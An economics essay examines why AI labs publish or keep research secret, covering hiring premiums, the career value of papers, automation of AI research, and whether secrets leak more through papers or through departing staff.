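Visa requirements limit many researchers' choice of employer. In Akcigit and colleagues' data on AI researchers in industry, the share born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the share born in China rose from 15% to 19% and in India from 8% to 10%. Many of those born abroad have probably become citizens or permanent residents, and the study doesn't report how many still depended on a visa.

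A visa can make it harder to leave a job over its publication policy. On an H-1B, a common American work visa, a researcher can change employers only if the new one files a petition for her. Universities are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas and companies generally are not, so a foreign researcher may find it easier to start at a university than to move from there to a lab. She might choose a secretive employer that can sponsor her over an open one that can't, so her choice would be weak evidence of how much she values publishing.

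*Skilled and Mobile* (2021) reports what AI researchers said about their immigration preferences in a survey. In autumn 2019, the survey team contacted 3,030 people who had presented papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them, living in 27 countries, completed the questionnaire. A similar survey could ask researchers to choose between jobs that differ in visa sponsorship, pay, computing power and publication policy, which would show how much of one they would trade for another.

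### How papers lead to jobs in industry

The earlier finding that an accepted paper raises its author's chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Referees there score each submission from 1 to 10. Miserocchi and colleagues found that editors accepted most papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most below 5. Between those scores, two papers with similar averages could get opposite decisions, partly because they had different editors.

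The team studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and followed their careers for up to three years. For the main comparison, they left out anyone who already worked at one of six "top firms" (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM). They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in referee scores, education, earlier papers and job history. Accepted authors were about 3 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to be at a top firm after one year, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely in the following two years.

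The benefit was largest for students and postdocs, growing from 4.3 points after one year to 9.4 after three, compared with only about 2 for people already employed in universities. Among students and postdocs, men became more likely to join a top firm. Women saw no lasting increase there, but were about 7 points more likely to be in a tenure-track academic job one to two years later.

ICLR posts both accepted and rejected papers online, so outsiders could read both groups' work. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore measured the value of the conference's approval. A researcher at a closed lab also gives up the public paper, and so could lose more than this estimate suggests.

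Their results are also somewhat dated for frontier labs, since the submissions end in 2020 and the job histories in 2023. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the six firms. The job histories come from online professional profiles that people fill in themselves. SSI discourages its staff from naming it on their profiles, so such data would miss some moves to the most secretive employers.

### Fewer papers after the move

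Publishing thus helps people get jobs in which they publish less. Both research teams found a large drop in publishing, although they compared different groups of people.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who moved | Academics who went into industry | Researchers whose first observed move was to one of the six top firms |
| Comparison group | Academics who moved to another university | Researchers who moved to a tenure-track job |
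| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Fall in papers per year | 64% | 57% overall, 46% for AI papers |

Akcigit and colleagues also found that the people who went into industry obtained 530% more patents, though from a low base, because few academics patent anything. The chance of obtaining at least one patent in a year rose by 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30. A patent restricts who may use an invention, but anyone can read it, so a researcher who patents more isn't necessarily more secretive, and her employer's secrets wouldn't appear in either her papers or her patents.

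Much of the fall in papers probably wasn't due to bans on publishing. The moves in the Akcigit comparison happened between 2004 and 2018, when several of the biggest technology companies let their researchers publish widely. Some of these researchers must have turned to product work, and others may have stopped writing papers because promotion no longer depended on it. Neither study can distinguish papers that a company blocked from papers that were never written. The fall would presumably be larger under a closed-by-default policy.

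Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science each year because researchers choose top firms over academic posts. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and urge caution. The estimate is too high if researchers try to impress recruiters by publishing unusually heavily just before they move, since that exaggerates the later drop in output, and too low if their output would have kept growing at a university.

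Another reason to think the estimate too high is that it counts each person who joined a top firm as one fewer academic, even though universities have a limited number of posts. Half of Work's interviewees said there weren't enough faculty positions. When one candidate goes to Google, another may take the university job. The public then loses only the difference between what the two would have published in that job, plus whatever the second person would have published elsewhere. That difference could still be large, since the people who joined top firms had been publishing more AI papers than those who took tenure-track jobs.

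Some papers also matter more than others. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms published less overall but became relatively more likely to produce AI papers among the most cited tenth. This could be because they had better computing, or because companies release only their more impressive results. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched people who entered industry with similar people who stayed in universities. They found that citations rose at first for those who moved, but that the gain shrank as they spent longer in industry.

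Some researchers avoid the choice by holding two jobs. In 2017–2021, 11.5% of AI researchers whose main job was at a university also had another job, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016, according to Akcigit and colleagues. The true share is probably higher, because their data leave out most consulting. These researchers can publish their university work while keeping their company work secret, if they can keep the two separate.

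### What another paper is worth

Another paper helps an established researcher's reputation less than a new PhD's, because employers know little about the new PhD. In a standard model of learning from imperfect evidence, employers start with a rough impression of a researcher's ability, which counts as much as k papers, and then average in the quality of every paper she publishes. If she has published n papers, her next one will have a weight of 1/(k + n + 1) in their new estimate. With k = 2, the next paper counts for a quarter of the estimate if she has published one, but only 1/23 if she has published twenty.

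Two moves in 2026 fit this pattern. Axios reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of *Attention Is All You Need*, left Google for OpenAI, and that John Jumper, who has a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Labs already knew that both were worth hiring, so neither needed to publish another paper to show it. If either of them cared about his new employer's publication policy, it was probably for some other reason.

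Chinese companies appear to set pay in a similar way. 华尔街见闻 reports that they base ordinary algorithm researchers' pay on their best academic papers and their experience on major projects. They pay core staff for knowing what the industry calls the "recipe", such as how to mix the training data and which training route to take. One headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. These people have valuable tacit knowledge, and recruiters already know who they are.

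The model treats ability as fixed, but a reputation in AI can become outdated quickly, and outsiders may no longer know whether a researcher who has published nothing for five years is still at the frontier. The model also covers only one motive for publishing, which is to signal skill. Other motives, such as recognition and a belief in open science, needn't weaken with age and might even strengthen once a researcher has enough money.

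A young researcher at a closed lab can show her ability in ways other than publishing. A job at a lab known to be selective is a recommendation. Some companies also list contributors in their models' technical reports. 华尔街见闻 describes a former researcher at the Chinese lab Zhipu who moved to a rival, Moonshot AI, and is listed as an author of its K3 report. SSI's recruit had shown his talent without papers by winning three first prizes in a student competition. But outsiders learn less from a name on a long list than from a paper that explains what its author did.

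Another paper does the most for a researcher's career just after her doctorate, so a researcher who wants both a reputation and a highly paid secret job has a reason to publish first and join a closed lab later. To get her to accept a publication ban straight after her doctorate, the lab may have to offer her more extra pay, relative to her salary, than it would offer an equally able researcher ten years older.

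## Why does openness at one employer make secrecy costlier at another?

A researcher who receives an offer from a closed lab compares it with the best job she could take instead. If that job would let her publish, and she cares about publishing, the closed lab has to compensate her for not being able to. The cost of secrecy to one lab therefore depends partly on the publication policies of the others.

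Few people can improve frontier models, so a lab that loses a candidate can't easily find another as good. Some of these people value publishing, and other employers with similar pay, computing power and research problems will let them do it. To staff a secret project, a lab therefore has to pay more than those employers, make do with candidates who don't mind secrecy, or relax its secrecy enough to win the others over. Each premise is necessary to the argument. If good candidates were plentiful, the lab could hire those who don't care about publishing. If nobody cared, it wouldn't have to compensate anyone for secrecy, and if no comparable employer allowed publishing, researchers who wanted to publish would have no better option.

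In Bostrom's version, demonstrating their skill matters most to the most capable young researchers, so a lab that forbids publishing should have particular trouble hiring them. Ilya Sutskever used the same reasoning in a 2016 email, telling OpenAI's other founders that sharing research helped recruitment.

### An invented example

Suppose ten equally useful researchers can each earn $1 million a year at an open lab, which has room for all of them. A new lab wants to hire some of them for a project that will publish nothing. Two would join for the same $1 million. One wants 5% more, two want 10% more, and four want 20%, 25%, 40% and 60% more. The tenth would refuse at any salary. The new lab can't tell who would accept less, so it pays everyone it hires the same salary.

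| Researchers hired | Premium the last one wants | Extra cost per year at equal pay | Extra cost if each got only her own premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | 10% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 6 | 20% | $1.2 million | $450,000 |
| 7 | 25% | $1.75 million | $700,000 |
| 8 | 40% | $3.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 9 | 60% | $5.4 million | $1.7 million |

The extra cost rises much faster than the number of researchers. The eighth researcher wants $400,000 above the going rate, but hiring her adds $1.45 million to the extra cost, because the other seven each get another $150,000.

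A secret lab that can't spend more has to hire fewer people. With a payroll of $8 million, an open lab can employ eight of the ten researchers, while the secret lab can employ only six, with $800,000 left over. Alternatively, the secret lab could let staff publish everything except their training methods. If that halved each premium, the lab could hire eight researchers for an extra $1.6 million instead of $3.2 million.

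### When the other labs close

Suppose every open lab adopts the same ban and keeps paying $1 million. The researcher who wanted 25% more to give up publishing now has only closed labs to choose from, so the secret project can hire her for $1 million. The same is true of everyone in the example except perhaps the tenth researcher, who might leave for a university. The premium disappears because no lab lets the researchers publish, even though they would still accept lower pay to do so.

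Universities would still allow publishing, but most researchers at this level would find them a poor substitute. At 2021 pay for the 99th percentile of AI researchers, someone choosing on salary and publishing alone would take the university job only if her publishing premium were almost 400%.

The premium can also shrink gradually as more labs become closed. Suppose a researcher wants 20% more for a closed job and must answer the closed lab before she knows whether an open one will hire her. If she is sure of an open offer at $1 million, she will ask the closed lab for $1.2 million. If she has no chance of one, she will accept $1 million, because her alternative is another closed job at that salary. If she has an even chance and goes by the average outcome, she should ask for $1.1 million. In general, if her full premium is r and her probability of getting an open offer is q, she needs a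 premium of only q × r.

Each lab that closes makes closing cheaper for the next, even without any agreement between them. In the example, a secret lab that hires six people pays an extra $1.2 million when all six are certain to get an offer from an open lab. If there are four open rivals, and each closure lowers the chance of such an offer by 25 percentage points, the extra cost falls to $900,000 after the first closure, $600,000 after the second, $300,000 after the third, and zero after the fourth.

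However, the labs that close first also hire the researchers who mind secrecy least. Suppose the remaining open labs will still take anyone. The first lab to close can hire two researchers who want no extra pay. The second has to attract people who want 5% and 10% more, and the third has to pay 20% more. Closing gets more expensive for each lab as long as open jobs are plentiful, and gets cheaper only once the open labs run short of vacancies.

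The number of open labs matters less than how many researchers they would hire. One large open employer that hired every good researcher who applied could force every other lab to keep paying researchers extra to accept secrecy, even if none of those labs published. An open start-up with twenty jobs would put little pressure on pay, because most researchers at closed labs would know they had little chance of being hired there.

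That large employer would also have a reason to stay open, because it would be the only place in industry for researchers who care most about publishing and could hire them without outbidding anyone. But it would give away its own discoveries while the closed labs kept theirs, so openness would benefit it only if it gained more from better recruitment than it lost to imitators.

Closures may also reduce the premium by changing what employers infer from a lack of publications. When most good researchers publish, an employer may suspect that a candidate with no recent papers has done nothing worth publishing. Once most good researchers work at closed labs, a gap in publications is normal and probably counts against a candidate less. The skill-signalling part of r could then fall along with q, although a researcher who wants recognition or believes in open science would be as unhappy about not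 publishing as before.

A lab in a closed industry may pay little extra per researcher but have to hire many more of them. A lone secretive lab can build on everyone else's papers, but if nobody publishes, Bostrom points out, each developer must make all the relevant discoveries itself. He expects this to favour large groups strongly, with a group's chance of winning rising more than in proportion to its size. If development is open and the winner is whoever adds the final insight to a shared stock of ideas, the chance might rise only roughly in proportion.

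### Who stays away from a secret project

When the secret lab in the example hires six people, it loses the three who want 25%, 40% and 60% more pay and the one who refuses. Because all ten are equally useful, it loses 40% of the available talent. If those four were each twice as productive as the others, it would lose 57%. Survey evidence that abler candidates want larger premiums suggests that a real lab is closer to the second case, though it also shows that some excellent people ask for nothing extra.

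Researchers who stay away from a secretive lab will probably work for an open rival and publish there. The secretive lab can learn from their papers, but so can everyone else. Its own discoveries also lose value if one of these researchers makes them independently. A lab can keep a result secret more securely if it employs everyone who could plausibly find it than if a few of them work elsewhere.

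Secrecy could also change who a project employs. Candidates who care more about money tend to ask for smaller premiums to do secret work, so a lab that relies on high pay to recruit them may end up with staff who are there for the pay. This is worrying if the project is dangerous and depends on its staff to object when something goes wrong. A lab that persuades candidates that publication is dangerous could instead attract people who accept secrecy because they want to protect the public. No study has compared the two groups inside AI labs.

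### Do firms publish in order to hire?

If the argument is right, a firm that needs scarce researchers should publish more. Ahmed found that recruitment led firms to publish more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring, which supports this prediction.

To test whether the need to hire leads firms to publish, Ahmed used differences in their exposure to AI, which he says directly affect how many AI specialists a firm wants but not how much AI research it publishes. Simply comparing job posts with papers would not have been enough, because a firm that is expanding its AI research will advertise more jobs and write more papers even if nobody there thinks of papers as a way to recruit. If AI happens to be more useful to a bank than to a furniture maker, the bank will want more AI specialists for reasons unrelated to publishing. If the bank then publishes more, the need to hire is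 the likely cause.

*The Big Reveal* (Ahmad, 2022), an earlier abstract of the same work that spells the author's name differently, adds that the link between recruitment and publication was especially strong when firms needed highly skilled people, such as those with PhDs. These people have the most bargaining power, so the result fits the argument.

The method works only if exposure to AI affects publication through hiring alone, but a firm with more uses for AI may also have more AI research to write about. Newly hired researchers also write papers, so a firm that hired fifty of them would probably publish more in their fields even if its policy didn't change, especially if they had PhDs. The abstracts don't explain how Ahmed separated that effect from a deliberate decision to publish in order to attract people.

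Using machine learning, Ahmad found that firms published their less commercially valuable papers, which is harder to explain by headcount alone. He interprets this as a compromise between recruiting scientists and preventing knowledge leaks. He also reports that the shortage of scientists did not increase the number of patent-paper pairs, in which a firm discloses the same project in both a patent and a paper. Firms usually patent things they hope to profit from, so the extra papers seem to have come mostly from other work.

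Secrecy is easier than the simple version of the argument implies, because a researcher who wants a reputation may not need to publish everything she finds. If a few papers on commercially unimportant subjects are enough, her employer can let her publish those and keep the training methods secret, at little extra pay. Such papers can still be scientifically impressive and greatly interest other researchers. This compromise offers much less to a researcher whose best work is on the secret methods.

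Firms have other reasons to publish. Bostrom mentions that doing original research openly helps a firm keep up with the state of the art, and that a firm can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Publishing to Coordinate*, propose that a company's AI papers encourage its suppliers to adopt AI. A supplier may hesitate to invest when it doesn't know what other suppliers will do, and a public paper shows all of them at once what the company is committed to. A large manufacturer might well publish for this reason, but this would not explain why papers cluster in the fields where a firm is recruiting.

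The data are also old. Ahmed was presenting them by July 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before Google tightened its publication rules in 2023. His results describe a period when the largest AI employers let their researchers publish widely, so most candidates who wanted to publish could find a good job that allowed it. Companies later published less while still competing fiercely for staff. This is consistent with his argument only if the commercial value of secrecy rose by more than researchers' bargaining power, or if publication limits at other employers weakened that power.

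### Credit for every step or for the last one

Scientists outside companies also have a reason to keep results secret, because doing so gives them a head start on the next result. Philosophers of science have built models to explain why scientists share anyway. In Remco Heesen's model, several scientists compete on a project with a series of stages, each of which yields a publishable result. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish the result at once and take the credit, or hide it and work on the next stage while the others catch up, at the risk that someone else publishes it first.

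Two invented cases show how the choice between publishing and secrecy depends on how credit is divided between a project's stages. In both, two equally fast scientists, Cara and Dev, are working on a project with two equally difficult stages, worth 100 points of credit in total. Cara has just finished the first stage. Dev hasn't, and he always publishes as soon as he can.

Suppose each stage is worth 50 points. If Cara publishes her first-stage result, she gets 50 points and has an even chance of winning the other 50, so she can expect 75. If she hides it, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before Dev finishes the first and getting all 100 points. Otherwise, Dev publishes the first stage and takes its 50 points, and Cara has an even chance of winning the remaining 50, so she can expect 25. Hiding the result therefore gives her an average of 62.5 points, so she should publish.

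If the first stage is now worth 10 points and the second 90, she should keep the first stage secret. Publishing it brings her 10 points and an even chance of 90 more, or 55 on average. Hiding it brings an even chance of all 100 and, if that fails, an even chance of 90, or 72.5 on average.

Heesen shows that scientists who want credit will share their intermediate results if each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, or if the early stages earn more than that. This is often roughly true in academic science, but in the development of very advanced AI, most of the reward may go to whoever finishes first. A company earns far more from selling the best model than from discovering that a certain training trick works.

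The philosopher Michael Strevens modeled whether rival research groups would agree to share their results. In his model, sharing makes every group more likely to reach the discovery eventually. If it speeds them all up equally, it doesn't change which group is likely to get there first, so every group gains from an agreement to share everything. But any one group could do better still by reading the others' results and hiding its own, so the agreement needs some way to punish cheats. The agreement is also less attractive to the leader if sharing helps the others more. A frontier lab that thinks it is a year ahead has little reason to publish training methods that would let its rivals catch up. Most safety research probably does less to change who is ahead, so labs have less reason to hide it.

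These models help explain why researchers and their employers disagree about publishing. In Heesen's model, the scientist who does the work both earns the credit and decides when to publish. At a company, the researcher gets credit for each paper, while the company gets most of the profit from the finished model. Her rewards look closer to the 50–50 case, and her employer's look closer to the 10–90 case. The publishing premium is what the employer must pay her to accept its choice. It should be smaller if she owns enough shares to gain from the final model.

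### Can a rich lab simply pay?

A frontier lab could easily afford the sums in the invented example. If each of SSI's 20 or so employees could have earned $1 million at an open lab and SSI paid all of them 60% more, secrecy would have cost it $12 million a year, or 0.04% of its $30 billion valuation. A valuation isn't cash, but a company worth that much can usually raise $12 million.

The cost would be modest for a bigger lab too. A 20% premium for 500 researchers who could each earn $1 million would cost $100 million a year, less than 2% of the roughly $6 billion in stock that OpenAI's employees reportedly received in 2025. The cost could be even lower if researchers want a fixed dollar amount rather than a percentage.

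Having to pay researchers more is therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded lab from choosing secrecy, but it matters more to a start-up or a government project with a fixed pay scale. For the richest labs, the more serious problem is losing people who won't work in secret for any salary, or who would want so much that paying everyone the same would be absurd. If one of them would have had the idea that put the lab ahead, the lab could lose far more than it saved on salaries, though it might never find out.

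### If AI does more of the research

The argument also assumes that skilled researchers will stay scarce. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic set out to track how much of its research and development AI was doing. It rated tasks on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 (which Anthropic calls "leads"), AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's model Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large pieces under close direction. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's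 most-used internal platform.

A person still supervises work at AL4, and Claude hadn't reached full autonomy in any area the company measured, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic could manage with a quarter fewer researchers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic compiled the index, which it calls a prototype, from its own Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

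METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, followed in November with an outside assessment after examining Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

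Staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated the help, or something else may have limited progress, such as computing power or the judgement of the people choosing which experiments to run. If judgement is the limit, the researchers who have it are still scarce. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

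Automation would make secrecy cheaper if labs used it to reduce their research staff. In the invented example, a lab that needed only two people for the work of six would hire the two who don't mind secrecy, and its extra cost would fall from $1.2 million to nothing. AI agents need no publishing premium. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A secret project with only 100 people could be very selective about whom it hired.

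A lab in a race might keep all six researchers and do far more research instead. Each researcher would then be worth more to the lab and to its rivals, so pay would rise. If the going rate doubled to $2 million, secrecy would cost $2.4 million for the six if premiums stayed the same in percentage terms, or $1.2 million if they stayed the same in dollars. The lab would also lose more in absolute terms whenever a good researcher turned it down.

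Automation could reduce the premium, because a paper is weaker evidence of a researcher's ability if AI did most of the work. The benefits of a reputation also take years to arrive, so a young researcher who expects AI to take over much of her job within five years has less reason to build one. She might prefer to earn as much as she can now, which would make her cheaper for a closed lab to hire. No one has yet measured whether researchers think this way.

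Faster research also gives a lab more to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A lab that believes its methods could double a competitor's pace would presumably pay a large premium to keep them secret.

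## Do secrets leak more through papers or through departing staff?

A publication ban stops a lab's methods from reaching rivals through papers, but staff who leave can still take those methods with them, along with their tacit knowledge. A ban can also change how many people leave, which of them rivals try to hire, and how much secret knowledge they have. A lab that stops publishing could therefore leak more than before.

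### What a rival learns from a paper

The simplest thing a rival can learn is that a method works. Before OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, a company considering a model of that size risked spending millions of dollars on a disappointment. OpenAI's results showed that the money would probably be well spent. A ban on papers keeps such a result secret only until the lab launches a product based on it.

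Most papers also explain how the method works. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 included hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts its weights. Finding good settings by trial and error takes a lot of computing. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time contributors, couldn't afford a search at that scale, so it based the settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on OpenAI's. Rough estimates from case studies of nine models similar to GPT-3 suggest that this saved EleutherAI about two weeks. Knowing all the settings of such a model would save a developer about 8% of the computing cost of replicating it, or $440,000 for GPT-3, though the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

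Papers leave out much of what it takes to make a large training run succeed. Five of the nine models came without their training code, and only EleutherAI released its whole training dataset. EleutherAI worked on its code from December 2020 until it released the model in February 2022. OpenAI's code might have saved it two months, and a suitable dataset perhaps another four weeks. Its engineers would still have had to adapt the code to their own hardware, because hardware differs between companies.

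Better-staffed rivals gain less from another developer's code. OpenAI's code would have saved Meta only about two weeks on OPT-175B, the model it released in May 2022 to match GPT-3. For the leading developers, code that comes out a year or more after the model probably saves a month at most, because they have their own equivalents. A new idea can help them much more, since they already have the computing power and experienced engineers to try it.

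All these figures are informed guesses, and they come from a period when developers disclosed more than many do now.

### What firms learn at conferences

Authors can fill some of the gaps in person by explaining what they tried first or why a particular setting matters. In *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) measured how much firms learn at scientific conferences, using 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010. They counted a firm as using a paper if it cited the paper in a patent within five years.

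Firms choose conferences on subjects that already interest them, so they would cite many of the papers there even if they hadn't taken part. To account for this, Baruffaldi and Poege compared papers from each conference a firm took part in with papers from similar conferences it skipped in the same year and subfield. But authors choose conferences too, and some may pick the one where they already know a firm's researchers.

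Baruffaldi and Poege dealt with this problem by looking at airline routes. A scientist choosing between two similar conferences is more likely to go to the one she can reach by a direct flight, and the airline's choice of routes has nothing to do with which firms will find her work useful. If firms make more use of papers whose authors had a direct flight to the firm's conference, the likely reason is that the firm and the authors were both there. They also controlled for lasting ties between each firm and each author's region, since a firm might cite its neighbours anyway. A direct flight raised the chance that a paper appeared at the firm's conference rather than a similar one by 6.9 percentage points, from an average of about 44%.

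The average chance that a firm cited a given paper was 0.17%. Being at the same conference raised that chance by 0.12 percentage points in the simple comparison and by 0.30 points in the flight-based estimate. The flight-based estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.54. It also applies to scientists who attend only when travel is easy. Firms may have few other chances to meet them, so the estimate could be too high for scientists in general.

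Firms learned from a conference only if they took a substantial part in it. Those that presented more papers learned more, while those that only sponsored the event, or made a minimal scientific contribution without sponsoring it, showed no gain. Taking part is cheap for a large company. Baruffaldi and Poege estimate that Google spent about $260,000 on the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where it had 75 papers.

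An open lab's researchers may therefore reveal more in conversation than they wrote down, but they also learn more from everyone else. A closed lab could send people to listen without presenting anything. It would probably learn less, but the data can't confirm this because they cover only firms that presented or sponsored. The data also miss any method that a firm used without patenting, and a lab would normally not patent a secret training technique.

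### A paper shows rivals whom to hire

Someone who reads an impressive paper can try to hire its authors. In *Reveal or Conceal*, Wu (2023) tested whether employers do this. She matched the public LinkedIn profiles of more than 40,000 people with doctorates from the top 60 American computer science departments to their conference papers and patent applications. She compared people at the same firm in the same year who had similar education and experience.

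Among employees outside six top technology firms (the same six as in Miserocchi et al.'s conference study), those with a new paper and no matching patent application were 3.5 percentage points (27%) more likely to change employer within a year than similar colleagues without a paper, and 1.8 points (51%) more likely to join one of the top firms.

These figures alone don't show that rivals were responding to the papers, because people who want to leave may write papers to improve their chances. Wu used patent applications for a better test. About 24% of papers from industry come with a patent application filed around the same time. Other researchers tend to cite these papers more often, which suggests they are better. But the American patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so during that time other firms can see the paper but not that the employer thought the work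 worth patenting.

If other firms rely on public information, they should be slow to hire the researchers who wrote these better papers, and they were. At first, these researchers moved less often than people whose papers had no matching application. Once the applications became public, they moved more often. Over a three-year horizon, they were 1.8 percentage points (13%) more likely to change employer and 1.3 points (35%) more likely to join a top firm.

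They didn't need to stay at first to get credit for their inventions, because American law requires a patent application to name everyone who contributed. Wu also found that people were no more or less likely to move once the patent was granted, typically three or more years after the application.

Wu reports in the abstract of a later version that computer scientists who publish at conferences are twice as likely to move to a top firm in the next year as similar colleagues who don't. This effect is larger than the earlier 51%, but that figure covered only people outside the top firms whose papers had no matching patent. She also estimates that early-career computer scientists would produce 16% less innovation if employers couldn't learn from public research records. Most of the loss would come from employers giving research work to the wrong people, and the rest from good researchers ending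 up at the wrong firms.

An employer may accept that loss if secrecy helps it keep its best people. In Wu's model, a firm that gives talented staff more research to do finds out sooner how good they are, but so do its competitors. A publication ban keeps competitors from finding out, potentially for much longer than 18 months. A ban should work best for researchers who aren't yet well known.

Leading labs may also be less likely than smaller firms to lose staff because their papers advertise them. Miserocchi and colleagues found that publishing an AI paper doubled the chance that someone at another firm would move to one of the six top firms the next year, but found no link between publishing and whether people already at those six firms stayed within the group. A move from Google to Meta counts as staying, though, so papers could still help one leading lab poach from another.

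Even with a ban, an employer can reveal its plans when it recruits. George Mason University's *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital* (2024) describes research by Yi Cao and his co-authors, who found that companies facing stronger technological competition post more specific job requirements. They need to attract suitable people, even if competitors can work out from the advert what they are building.

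### When a ban makes leaks worse

People who move between companies seem to take useful knowledge with them. Researchers at the University of Southern California found that inventors who switched between Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon produced more impactful patents afterwards (Chan, 2023, *Big Tech Inventor Mobility Leads To Higher Productivity*). The inventors may have brought ideas from their old employers, but they may also have had better colleagues or more suitable work at the new ones.

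When a lab publishes nearly everything, a departing researcher can bring her new employer little that it couldn't have read, apart from her tacit knowledge. If the lab bans publication, she also takes unpublished methods. Each departure therefore gives away more, and there will be more departures if the ban itself drives people away.

A hypothetical lab makes 100 valuable discoveries a year. It publishes five, and departing staff take a fifth of the other 95 to rivals. The table shows how many discoveries would leak each year if the lab banned papers, depending on how its staff and rivals reacted.

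| Policy and reaction | Published | Taken by departing staff | Total leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective publishing | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Ban, same share taken by staff | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ban, more people leave | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Ban, rivals find it harder to see whom to hire | 0 | 15 | 15 |

If a lab publishes a share p of its discoveries and departing staff take a share m of the rest, a ban on publishing increases the total leak when it raises m by more than p(1 − m). For this lab, that threshold is 0.05 × 0.8, or four percentage points. If the lab had published half its discoveries, the threshold would have been 40 points, so a ban would almost certainly have reduced the leak.

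A lab that already withholds its valuable results has little to gain from banning its remaining papers, and even a modest rise in departures would leave it worse off. Ahmad found that firms mostly published their less commercially valuable work, which suggests that many were in this position. A lab that publishes its best methods has far more to gain from a ban.

Counting discoveries gives both kinds of leak equal weight, but they do different amounts of harm. Every competitor can read a paper, while a departing researcher at first informs only her new employer. But she can also answer questions, spot mistakes and say which experiments failed. A lab with one close rival might rather have a method published than lose its inventor to that rival. Someone worried about the method spreading to every country and company would usually rather the inventor changed jobs.

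To find out which effect is larger, researchers would first need to compare departures from labs before and after they changed their publication rules with departures from similar labs that didn't. They could make this comparison with the kind of data that Akcigit and colleagues assembled. However, employment records show where people went, but not what they knew or whether their new employers used that knowledge.

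Measuring the leak directly would require a lab's internal records of who had access to which methods, and when rivals adopted them. A rival that starts using a method after hiring someone who knew it may still have discovered it independently. A fairer test would compare methods that departing staff knew with similar methods at the same lab that they didn't know. If the new employer adopted the first group sooner, staff had probably carried them over. Labs have obvious reasons not to share these records, although a court can sometimes order them to.

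### What the law can stop

A lab normally asks employees to sign a confidentiality agreement. Wu quotes one from a lawsuit between the software companies Cloudera and Databricks. The employee who signed it promised not to disclose proprietary information, including inventions made on the job, or use it outside that job. Such an agreement doesn't prevent an employee from working for a competitor, and the lab can enforce it only if it finds out that the employee broke it.

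The lab may also sue for trade secret misappropriation under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, but it must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. In January 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by a woman who said OpenAI had copied ideas she developed in its public AI tool. As Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains, she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. A lab whose staff paste its methods into an outside chatbot could face the same objection.

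Courts distinguish an employer's secrets from an employee's own skill, and much of a researcher's tacit knowledge probably counts as skill. In 2020, a California appeals court ruled for Apple, the defendant, holding that a company doesn't misappropriate trade secrets just by hiring someone who still has knowledge from working at a competitor. Otherwise, the court reasoned, trade-secret law would work like a non-compete clause, in which employees promise not to work for rivals after leaving.

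California does not enforce non-compete clauses against employees. Since January 2024, its ban has also covered agreements signed in other states, and employers must tell staff that such clauses are void, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets because the new job is so similar to the old one. California courts reject this argument, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*. A lab there must show that someone acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

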